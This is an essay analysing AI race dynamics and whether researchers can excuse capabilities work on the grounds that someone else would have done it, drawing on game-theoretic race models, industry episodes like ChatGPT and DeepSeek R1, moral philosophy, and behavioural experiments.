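### Anthropic's six weeks

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, a delay Amodei called "very substantial". He explained that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This is roughly consistent with measurements, in which the median model stays on top for a little over six weeks.

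Yet Lifland estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Both men can be right, because Amodei was talking about Anthropic's competitive position and Lifland about when dangerous capabilities would arrive. Anthropic's next model may well come out six weeks later than it would have, which gives competitors six more weeks to win Anthropic's customers.

It is less clear how much of the lead Anthropic loses for good. Its other research continues, so later models may make up most of the lost time, and its position would then recover too. In the example of two labs expected to arrive together, losing a full six weeks would cut one lab's chance of being first from 50 to 32 per cent, but losing two or three days would cut it only to about 49.

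The loss could be even smaller if the delay took away little training time. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has given up "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead at many points. It has nevertheless stayed at the front, and Gul counts it among the three companies competing there. That suggests a lead of a few weeks or months has not been decisive so far, although holding back a finished model sets a company back less than it seems if it can use the model itself.

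The same reasoning applies to a researcher who gets a model out six weeks early. The employer may have the best model for most of the time a leading model typically keeps its lead, while dangerous capabilities arrive only a few days sooner. In that case, "someone else would have done it" is reasonable to say about the danger, but it understates how much the researcher helped the company.

### How followers catch up

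Being first has drawbacks as well as benefits. Askell and colleagues point out that later companies can use the leader's research without paying for it, know more about what customers want and what regulators will allow, and have fewer old commitments to work around. Some researchers who have studied other industries argue that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Askell and colleagues therefore accept that there may be no first-mover advantage in AI, and analyze what happens if there is at least a moderate one.

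Askell and colleagues also question whether AI development has a finish line. The winner of a patent race can stop, but AI companies may have to keep developing new capabilities to stay ahead, so reaching one first is valuable only until the next one matters more. The lead won't necessarily keep changing hands, though, as they cite work which found that research races with no finish line tend to leave one firm in permanent control.

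AI developers who are behind can catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) warned that this could undercut American limits on chip sales, since Chinese developers can draw on the abilities of their American rivals' models.

It would help to explain how companies with so little compute stay so close to the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But in April 2026 Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released a model that scored almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 had eight months earlier.

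Leaders can make copying harder, though. Better safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed Chinese developers, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai missed its planned November date for a new flagship model partly because of these safeguards. Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it also loses access to computing power abroad.

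A company that used its best model only for its own research would give followers no answers to train on. The lead has changed hands many times since 2024, but companies were selling their best models within months of building them. Those changes are therefore better evidence about commercial competition than about a future in which the most valuable use of a model is to build the next one in secret.

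### What would show that a small lead is decisive

If small leads were becoming decisive, models or companies would stay on top for longer. Well-funded followers would stop training frontier models because they saw no way to catch up, as in the patent race. Customers would stay with the company they chose first even after a rival had offered a clearly better model for a year. None of this has happened yet, and the success of late entrants such as Xiaomi and Meituan is evidence against small leads becoming decisive.

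Measuring the lead in months could be misleading, however, because the same lead contains more progress once research speeds up. If research became ten times faster, a three-month lead would contain as much progress as 30 months do today. The warning sign would be a growing difference between what the first and second developers' models can do, even if the second developer still catches up after the same number of months.

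The missing quantity is K, the time it takes to turn a capability into power. Hacking is probably the best place to measure it, because models already differ widely in hacking ability and defenders can respond. If companies can find and repair the flaws that a new model exploits within a few weeks, a three-month lead gives an attacker little lasting advantage. If repairs take a year, and an attacker can use the flaws to shut down a rival's data centres or steal its models, three months may be enough to gain a lasting advantage.

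## How one advance makes rivals speed up

A lab that gets ahead may not keep its full lead, because its rivals may respond. When one company shows something new, the others may decide that more is possible than they had thought, or that they are further behind. They may then hire more people, buy more chips or cut short their safety tests. Race escalation means that someone's advance leads rivals to work harder or be less careful.

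Escalation can feed on itself. Suppose that for every week lab A gains, lab B finds a way to gain r weeks, and that A responds to B's gains in the same way. After a one-week advance by A, B gains r weeks, A gains another r² weeks, and so on. The gains add up to

1 / (1 − r²) weeks for A and r / (1 − r²) weeks for B.

If r is 0.5, A ends up 1.33 weeks ahead of its old schedule and B ends up 0.67 weeks ahead of its own. If A was going to reach a dangerous capability first, it now gets there 1.33 weeks early, so the pass-through is above 1, which exponential growth alone couldn't cause. If r reaches 1, the gains keep growing until the labs run out of money, chips or people.

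The argument that someone else would have done the work also applies to the reaction it provokes from rivals. If another lab would have shown the same thing ten weeks later, rivals would have reacted ten weeks later. But the effect of their early reaction can outlast those ten weeks. Finding a new method early may no longer matter once everyone would have had it anyway, but a data centre that a rival started ten weeks early may still open ten weeks early. The effect is larger if the same progress would otherwise have come in small steps that alarmed nobody.

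Rivals can only react to advances they can see. If an engineer at a secretive lab makes training slightly cheaper, rivals won't respond until the lab releases a better model. Escalation therefore depends mostly on releases, publications and demonstrations, and a researcher's share of the blame depends on how much their work contributed to these.

### A lead as a safety margin

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how a race reduces caution. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

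A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the rival, because that is the chance its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The rival is indifferent between the two when

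s − D = s(1 − e), so s = D / e.

The leader chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. If the leader were more careful, the rival would gain by undercutting it. If the leader were less careful, it would be taking extra risk to win a race it was already winning.

When e is 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 50 per cent chance of a safe outcome. If an engineer at the rival lab makes an advance that cuts the lead to 0.4, the chance falls to 40 per cent. The engineer's work adds ten percentage points to the risk of disaster, even though the leader still builds the AI first.

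An advance by the leader has the opposite effect. If its lead grows from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance of a safe outcome rises to 60 per cent. If both teams get the same advance, nothing changes. Overtaking can be worse than catching up. If a rival gains 0.6 on a leader who was 0.5 ahead, the rival then leads by only 0.1, and the chance of a safe outcome drops to 10 per cent.

This result depends on the leader knowing the size of its lead and using as much of it for safety as it can without being overtaken. A company that uses its lead to win customers gets no safety from it. The model also holds capabilities fixed, so teams can respond to a rival by taking less care but not by working harder.

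### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams take more risks when they know more. Teams that know they are almost level have much more reason to gamble than teams that don't know where they stand. Suppose there are two teams with e at 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. By their formulas, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both teams know both.

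More competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams instead of two, it rises from zero to 60 per cent when nobody knows anything, and from 42 to 67 per cent when everyone knows everything. An advance that draws new companies into the race could therefore do more harm than one that makes existing companies hurry.

These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins, even if its margin is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption in a model that began as work for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They studied two states developing a dangerous technology, and gave each a chance of winning that depends on its lead in performance, meaning capability minus safety:

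chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)).

The number m measures how decisive small leads are. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and 88 per cent if m is 20. In the older model, m is infinite.

Races with a higher m are mostly more dangerous, because cutting corners raises the chance of winning by more. Learning about a rival's capabilities can raise or lower the risk. Two states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut back sharply on safety if they discover they are close. In the paper's main illustration, making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when m is above about 6. So a public demonstration of a new AI system does most harm when the developers are close together and m is high, meaning that small leads decide who wins. According to the paper, m is likely to be high when a technology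 is an iteration of an existing one, as much of AI development is.

Sputnik is the paper's example of close rivals and public information. President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority for the American satellite programme until the Soviet launch in October 1957. The United States then launched its own satellite in January 1958. The replacement delay was about four months, but the space race went on for more than a decade. But the example doesn't show that those four months caused the race, since an American satellite in January might have provoked the Soviet Union in much the same way.

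Even a false claim of an advance can cause escalation. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had, hoping the United States would give up competing. The United States instead began a rapid build-up. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons secret and set off no race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they are a weak test of it.

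In the GovAI model described in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up, provided it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. But if the two sides are bitter enemies, a wider gap between them can increase the danger.

### Google's code red

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to a Forbes report that Willison (2025) quotes, the company had shelved the chatbot that autumn and came back to it only when its more specialised alternatives failed to catch on internally. More than a million people used ChatGPT in its first five days.

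ChatGPT's technology wasn't necessarily better than what Google and Meta already had, as the computer scientist Mark Riedl pointed out in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). Meta had released a similar chatbot three months earlier, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, thought people found it boring because Meta had made it so safe. Google and Meta mainly learned from ChatGPT how much people wanted a less cautious chatbot. Timnit Gebru, who used to help lead Google's ethical AI team, thought Google had held back because it had no strong business reason to risk its reputation. Now Google might see a threat to its main business.

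Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, upended the work of many groups to respond to ChatGPT, according to a memo and a recording that Grant and Metz described in The New York Times. The company declared a "code red", proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms, and moved staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products. Moving safety staff to product work increases a company's development effort and reduces its caution.

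Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing in February 2023, and Google followed about six weeks later with Bard. One Google employee who tested Bard before its launch called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Two Google reviewers tried to stop the launch, according to a New York Times article that apicciano reproduces at length in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*. The article also quotes an email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote that the first company to introduce a product would win in the long run just because it had started first, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks."

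Schillace may have been wrong that an early start decides who wins, since ChatGPT's didn't lock in the market. But escalation depends on what people believe about a lead, and executives who think a few weeks will decide everything will cut corners to save that time.

### Anthropic's unreleased chatbot

Anthropic finished training an early version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022, but Amodei decided to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and a race began anyway. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had done the right thing, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

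In February 2026 he gave a rough estimate of the decision's effect. "Probably the world gained a few months," he said, according to NDTV. He added that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI as a result.

Holding Claude back could have postponed the race by perhaps a few months, because ChatGPT would have started it anyway. It probably postponed dangerous AI by less, since research continued during those months and a delay in the rush for products and investment only partly delays dangerous AI. The estimate of a few months also assumes that Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did, although it came from a company of about 50 people that few outsiders had heard of.

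Amodei's decision to hold back could have had some value even though the race started anyway. If starting it three months earlier would have been harmful, the delay did some good. Someone could still use this episode to defend releasing first, since Anthropic lost a great deal by holding back and didn't prevent the race.

### Ten billion dollars, or one to four weeks

Habryka guessed, in the comments under Christiano's post about RLHF, that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research. His reasons were that it had sparked an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

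Christiano asked how that compared with all investment in AI. Habryka put the total for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside large companies, and Christiano said he would probably agree with an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. He guessed that this could bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if investment rose for only one year. Including other effects, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence by one to four weeks.

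So the $10 billion and the few weeks are broadly compatible estimates. The two men disagreed about how much harm each dollar did. Habryka thought money that followed ChatGPT would go more directly towards general intelligence than most AI investment, and guessed that each dollar would speed up its arrival three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives roughly three to ten weeks. Habryka also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. When an analyst estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after launch, Habryka raised his figure for its impact by half.

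These are guesses that neither man could check. Christiano thought the people ChatGPT drew into the field probably mattered more than the change in dates. In Armstrong's model, five teams can be much more dangerous than two, even if none of them finishes earlier.

Only part of this effect came from the research behind ChatGPT. Habryka credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, while another participant thought people were excited mainly because it was free and easy to use. Christiano later guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. By his estimates, a single product release sped things up more than several years of his research. This makes some sense if rivals react to what they can see.

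### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed comparable to leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. Investors at first worried that companies would need fewer chips if they could build good AI cheaply, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in a day. It regained some of this the next day. A year later, Insurance Journal (2026) called the idea that AI had become so much easier and cheaper to develop "largely a mirage so far".

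OpenAI responded to DeepSeek's R1 by saying it would bring some launches forward. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model impressive and the competition invigorating, and added that "we will pull up some releases", as quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*.

The longer-lasting response may have been in China. Fortune (2025) reported that by late March the Hang Seng Tech index of Chinese technology shares had risen 35 per cent since the start of the year. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) describes changes of strategy and a surge in new open models and developers over the following year. Even so, a commentary published by Tufts University in January 2026 found that American companies had kept their lead by every available measure. It quoted DeepSeek's own view that the best closed models had been improving faster than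 open ones.

It is hard to tell how much of the Chinese growth was escalation, because DeepSeek let anyone download R1, so other developers could build on it as well as feel threatened by it. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* notes that the comparison with Sputnik is imperfect partly because China and the United States use each other's research and tools. If R1 had been equally impressive but secret, rivals might have felt just as much pressure with less to copy.

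By the end of 2025, OpenAI was now the one reacting to Google. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Altman had declared a code red of his own after Google's Gemini 3 came out, and had promised a new reasoning model the following week. A model due within a week must be nearly finished, so a reaction this fast can shorten the testing before a release but can't do much to speed up the research behind the model.

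ChatGPT probably provoked a stronger response than either of these later releases because Google still had much room to speed up. In the feedback formula, r should fall as companies approach the limits of what they can spend and build. A new model from one lab may now lead its rivals to rush a launch but add few chips or researchers.

### Whether the race was coming anyway

One objection to the ChatGPT example is that something else would soon have started the race. Microsoft's ethicists had raised concerns about a planned chatbot around May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Google began giving the public limited access to its own chatbot that August and, according to former Google engineer Blake Lemoine, had planned a full release by the end of the year. Some of Google's best researchers had already left to found companies such as Character.AI and Cohere, and image generators had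 shown that the public was interested.

Other evidence suggests that public chatbots could have arrived later than they did. OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT, Anthropic had chosen not to release Claude, and Google employees had been sending memos about adding chat to search for years. Google had good reasons to ignore the memos, because a single direct answer leaves less room for advertising and could make the company liable for mistakes.

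I think somebody was likely to set off a similar rush within a year or so, but much less likely to do so within a few weeks. If the rush would otherwise have started six months later, Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks implies that powerful AI would have been delayed by between 4 and 15 per cent of that time. The rush might also have been smaller if it had begun with a gradual release by Google, which might have alarmed companies less.

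The replaceability defence is therefore roughly right that ChatGPT didn't create the race from nothing, but the release may still have affected when the race began and how recklessly companies competed.

### Alarm as well as haste

A visible advance can also alarm people who want to slow down. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, had long told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time. Bengio (2026) recalls that when ChatGPT came out, he realised the field was much further along than he had assumed and decided to devote his life to reducing the risks. He has since founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, to which the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million in 2026.

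The public and governments reacted too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lists what followed in 2023. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. President Biden signed an order requiring developers to share safety test results, and 28 countries signed a declaration about AI risks at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Britain and the United States then set up institutes to study AI safety.

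If the race would have come later without ChatGPT, much of this caution would have too. Suppose the release made people take the danger seriously six months sooner but brought powerful AI forward by only one to four weeks. People would then have had at least five extra months between taking the danger seriously and having to face it. In that case, an early public release could be safer than a late one, especially if companies would otherwise have built equally powerful models out of public view.

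But alarm only helps if it leads to action. Google reorganised its teams within weeks of ChatGPT's release, while the Bletchley summit came 11 months after the release, and the companies didn't pause in 2023. By October 2026 Bengio was urging researchers who care about safety to leave the leading companies, because he thought safety work there wasn't slowing the race enough.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

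Roussel and his co-authors think growing alarm could eventually stop a race, even if each state cares only about itself. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe for both. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale.

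If the states are level, the winner takes everything, and luck plays only a modest part (an uncertainty parameter of 0.1), the formulas give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, both states race. Above that, a state does better to pause if its rival pauses too, and above about 8.9, it does better to pause even if its rival races. Between the two thresholds, both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes, and which one the states reach depends on whether they trust each other.

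A small advance can upset that trust. Suppose C is 2, so two evenly matched states could both agree to pause. Now one pulls ahead by 0.1, which is two-thirds of what a state gains by racing against a rival that pauses. The state that is behind will now pause only if C is above about 2.8, because it expects to lose if both are careful, so it races. The leader won't pause alone unless C is above about 4.3, so it races too.

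In Armstrong's model, the same gain by the leader would have made the outcome safer, because the leader can use a longer lead to take a little more care and the rival is better off letting it win. In the model discussed here, states can only pause completely or accept a 15 per cent risk, and the one that is behind can still win by luck. An engineer who hopes to make the world safer by extending a leader's advantage is assuming that Armstrong's model is closer to the truth.

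A moratorium depends on the cost that governments perceive, and Roussel and colleagues take the events since 2023 as evidence that this cost is rising. However, C is the cost of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning. A release like ChatGPT can make AI look both more dangerous and more valuable, and if a government's estimates of the cost and the value both double, C does not change.

The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker in a one-time race, and leaves out how each would check that the other had stopped. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Critics replied that a country that stopped alone would give its rivals an advantage. They pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose head had already announced a plan to build superintelligence and invest more than $53 billion.

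## What happens when many people rely on the same defence

A researcher who holds back, like a country that stops alone, may achieve little because others carry on. Thousands of researchers could make this argument and each be right, even though their combined work makes AI advances arrive sooner.

Conjecture called Christiano's reasoning "dangerous decision theory" because small accelerations add up when many people rely on the same defence. The size of the total depends on how their efforts combine.

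### Adding up 500 half-days

Suppose 500 researchers each bring a critical date forward by half a day. If the effects add up, the date comes 250 days earlier. If the researchers instead form 100 groups of five, and all five people in a group make the same discovery, the date comes only 50 days earlier.

They may also compete for chips. Suppose one researcher working alone would gain half a day, but the total grows only with the number of researchers to the power of 0.55, the exponent in Greenblatt's model of software progress. The 500 together then gain

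0.5 × 500^0.55 = 15 days.

Christiano had this in mind when he wrote of "diminishing returns to simultaneous human effort". That seems to answer Conjecture, but it depends on what the half-day measures. Here it is what one researcher would achieve if nobody else were working. If one researcher stopped while the other 499 carried on, the loss would be much smaller, about 24 minutes. Five hundred of those losses add up to a little over eight days, although the group gained 15. If five people make the same discovery, any one of them could stop without losing anything, so their individual losses add up to zero even though together they gained half a day.

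So diminishing returns shrink each person's effect more than they shrink the group's. If all the researchers honestly work out what would be lost if they alone stopped, the sum of their answers is too low. (The sum can also be too high. If a discovery needs two people, each can truthfully say that it wouldn't have happened without them, and adding their claims counts it twice.)

Christiano's better reply is that safety research accounts for only a small part of capabilities progress. If that part were 2 per cent over five years, safety researchers would together have advanced the field by about five weeks, however many of them relied on the same defence. But this limit applies only to safety researchers. If everyone who works on AI capabilities uses the defence, their speedups add up to nearly all of the field's progress.

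### Glover's bandits and Parfit's assassins

The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed the general problem in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One of his examples was a job in chemical weapons, like George's. Glover distinguished acts that make a tiny difference from acts that make none, according to *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of Pomona College lecture notes on the paper.

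To address harms too small to notice, Glover imagined 100 villagers who each have 100 beans for lunch. A hundred bandits arrive, and each takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but all of them lose their lunch. Glover thought we should count each bandit's harm as a share of the total instead of zero. Since each bandit stole 100 beans, that share is one whole lunch.

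By this principle, the 500 researchers who share chips are each responsible for a five-hundredth of 15 days, or about 44 minutes. One student in the Pomona class objected that such shares, like one driver's contribution to Los Angeles smog, are often too small to make an act wrong. Another thought Glover only wanted to show that we do harm more often than we think. Even that modest conclusion matters when the stakes are high. In the example of the safeguard with an unknown date, 44 minutes means about 42 expected deaths.

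Glover's principle fits harms that build up bit by bit. It is less clear what it implies when five people make the same discovery, since the discovery would still be made if one of them stayed at home. Glover was not convinced by the common response to such cases, "what if everyone did it?", because the answer depends on how we describe the act. The same act can be accurately described as telling a lie or as telling a lie to prevent a murder. A researcher could likewise describe a project as speeding up AI or as teaching models to follow instructions, and most people would want everyone to do the second but not the first.

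Derek Parfit discussed acts that make no difference in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. The second mistake is to think that if an act is wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act can matter. Suppose two assassins shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed the victim instantly. Each assassin can say that the victim would have died anyway. If that excuses them both, nobody has done anything wrong. Parfit answered that an act that harms no one by itself may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm.

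*Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann, 2014) reports several objections to Parfit's principle. One is that Parfit doesn't explain why a single act should be forbidden when only the set of acts does harm. Parfit also limited the principle himself. He thought that what people must do depends on what others do, and that nobody has to hold back if the harm will happen anyway. A researcher who expects the field to carry on without them could accept Parfit's principle and keep working.

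Unlike Parfit, Frank Jackson held that neither assassin's act is wrong, because neither was needed to cause the death. Spiekermann points out that in Jackson's version both assassins are certain to shoot and decide independently. If there were a one in ten chance that the second would miss, the first would add a one in ten chance of death, and the expected-value argument would apply. Researchers are rarely that certain that someone else would do their work, and they often influence each other.

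A third approach is to ask who caused the harm, whether or not they made a difference. Corey Katz, writing in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2023), imagines 10,000 strangers who each throw a rock at a man when ten rocks would be enough to kill him. Katz thinks every one of them caused the man's death. He counts an act as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough for the result. If a proposal needs three votes and gets four, no single vote was needed, but each vote belongs to a group of three that was just large enough, so all four count as causes.

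Katz concludes that someone who buys a slave-made dress from a huge retailer is complicit even if the purchase changes nothing. But he doesn't think this usually makes the purchase wrong overall, because the buyer's contribution is so small. A researcher who makes a discovery alone can't claim that their contribution was small, because the person who would have replaced them was ready to make the discovery but didn't contribute to it.

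These replies differ in whether they depend on a speedup. If we judge an act by its expected effect, it is harmful only if it might change when or how the work is done, and Jackson would agree. Glover's argument about shares and Parfit's about sets apply only if the group speeds up the work, though no single researcher has to. Katz's account of complicity, like Williams's objection on George's behalf, could count against the work even if the whole group sped up nothing. But Katz's account doesn't help much in deciding whether a week's speedup is much worse than an hour's.

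### When colleagues reason alike

Spiekermann tentatively suggests that an act can be wrong because of the harm it could cause in combination with what others might do. People would then have to consider how others are likely to act. This is easier for safety researchers, because many of them read the same essays and weigh the same arguments.

Suppose 500 researchers face the same choice, and one of them thinks the replaceability defence is equally likely to convince 20 per cent or 80 per cent of such people. If it convinces this researcher, the 80 per cent figure becomes four times as likely as the 20 per cent figure, so the researcher should expect 68 per cent of the others to go ahead. If it doesn't, the researcher should expect 32 per cent to go ahead, which is about 180 fewer people.

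Decision theorists disagree about whether those 180 people should count. In causal decision theory, only an act's effects matter, and one researcher's private choice doesn't make anybody else go ahead. In evidential decision theory, it also matters that the choice is evidence of what the others will do, so if each person gains half a day and the effects add, the researcher would be deciding about 90 days. A common reply is that the researcher learns how convincing the defence is by thinking about it, so going ahead provides no further evidence.

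Counting everyone who relies on the same defence doesn't by itself turn good work into bad, because the benefits multiply along with the harms. It matters most when one person's effect is zero because someone else would replace them. The work may not get done if the next person in line is another safety researcher who would turn it down for the same reasons, but it probably will if the next person has never worried about AI risk.

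Habryka similarly said that Schulman might have held back on RLHF if Christiano had argued for holding back. This argument doesn't require evidential decision theory, since Christiano would have been influencing Schulman directly.

### The unilateralist's curse

Colleagues who disagree create a different problem. Suppose eight groups have all found the same technique and are deciding whether to publish it. The harm would in fact exceed the benefit by one unit, but each group's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. Each then has a 16 per cent chance of concluding that publication would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one of the eight publishes is

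1 − 0.84^8 = 75 per cent.

When anyone can act alone, the most optimistic group decides for everyone, and that group is likely to have made a mistake. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. If the groups published only when at least half of them were in favour, the chance of publication would be below 3 per cent. Conjecture thought that research on AI capabilities had this problem.

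The curse makes the replaceability defence true for most of the groups. If one group is going to publish, the other seven can each correctly say that holding back won't keep the technique secret. The most optimistic group can't say this unless another is close behind.

Groups that think alike tend to make the same mistakes, so the unilateralist's curse affects them less. A researcher whose colleagues share her judgement has more reason to treat the decision as a joint one. If they disagree with her, she has more reason to ask what they know before acting.

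People may also go ahead when they judge the danger correctly, because they get the benefit and others bear most of the harm. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) argues that AI development can have this structure, and cites the economist Thomas Schelling's work on why the problem gets worse with more participants. Suppose going ahead earns a company 10 and causes 30 of harm, shared equally among all the companies. With two companies, each bears 15 of the harm it causes and does better to stop. With ten, each bears 3 and does better to continue, but if all ten continue, each gains 10 and loses 30.

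Each company that goes ahead here adds 30 units of harm, even if most of it falls on the others. That makes this case different from replaceability, though the two are easy to confuse because one company's restraint seems pointless in both.

### Mice, donations and being replaceable

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they think someone else would do the same thing. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk and Szech, 2017), 124 people in Germany, mostly students, watched a video of mice being gassed, then chose between saving a mouse and taking €10 to have it killed. Another 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. If one or more people in a group took the money, all eight mice died.

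Among those who decided alone, 46 per cent chose the money. In the groups, 58.6 per cent did, and every group's mice died. (The mice were left over from laboratories that would otherwise have killed them all, which the participants learned only afterwards.)

The rule, more than a collapse of morals, explains why every mouse died. If people in groups had behaved like those who decided alone, the chance that all eight would refuse the money was only 0.54^8, or 0.7 per cent. As with the unilateralist's curse, the outcome depended on the least scrupulous member. The share of people who took the money was 46 per cent among those who decided alone and 58.6 per cent among those in groups.

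People who thought their choice was more likely to matter were less willing to kill. For every ten percentage points of extra confidence that all seven others would refuse, the share who took the money fell by 8.4 points. Most participants underestimated how replaceable they were. About three-quarters put the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome at 3.5 per cent or more, when the actual rate of refusal implies about 0.2 per cent. Of those who put the chance at zero, about 18 per cent still refused the money.

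A second experiment replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. People could donate €15 or keep €10, and in the groups, if one person kept the money, the group's whole €120 donation was lost. Of those deciding alone, 39.7 per cent kept the money. This rose to 58.3 per cent in groups that chose simultaneously and 72.1 per cent in groups that chose one after another. In these sequential groups, once somebody had kept the money, almost everyone who chose later did too, but the donation was already lost, so their choices did the charity no further harm.

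When the groups learned what had happened and chose again, the share of selfish choices rose by another 12.5 points in the simultaneous groups and 14.2 in the other groups. The share barely changed among people who decided alone. In the final version of the study, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) also concluded that beliefs about being pivotal were a main driver of the results.

The effect can be much larger in a market. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, describes an experiment in which people traded for profit and each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. When traders could exchange only one unit each, 16 per cent attempted trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm. When any trader could serve the whole market, so that others could easily replace anyone who held back, 83 per cent did. Traders considered this behaviour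 about equally inappropriate in both markets, even though it was far more common in the second.

Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir had found more resistance to the excuse in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017). Participants didn't use "if I don't do it, someone else will" where a social norm clearly condemned the selfish act, but became more selfish where there was no such norm. In the 2023 journal version, Bartling and Özdemir wrote only that their data were consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the effect. The vaccine experiment suggests that disapproval alone may not be enough to limit it.

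Researchers also dispute how much markets have to do with it. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir found that repetition, rather than trading, explained the result of an earlier mouse experiment by Falk and Szech. That criticism doesn't apply to the group experiments, where the difference appeared the first time people chose. Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) show theoretically that intense competition needn't weaken the ethics of profitable firms that care about consequences, though it may lower the standards of non-profits and unusually ethical suppliers. AI may be closer to the second case, since OpenAI began as a non-profit and Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful.

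### Resignation at the laboratories

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026. About 100 million people saw his posts warning of the danger, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills.

In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), Coxon told TIME of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among his former colleagues, in a passage that Bengio later quoted. He said people had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible, even if they saw a decent chance of everything spiralling out of control.

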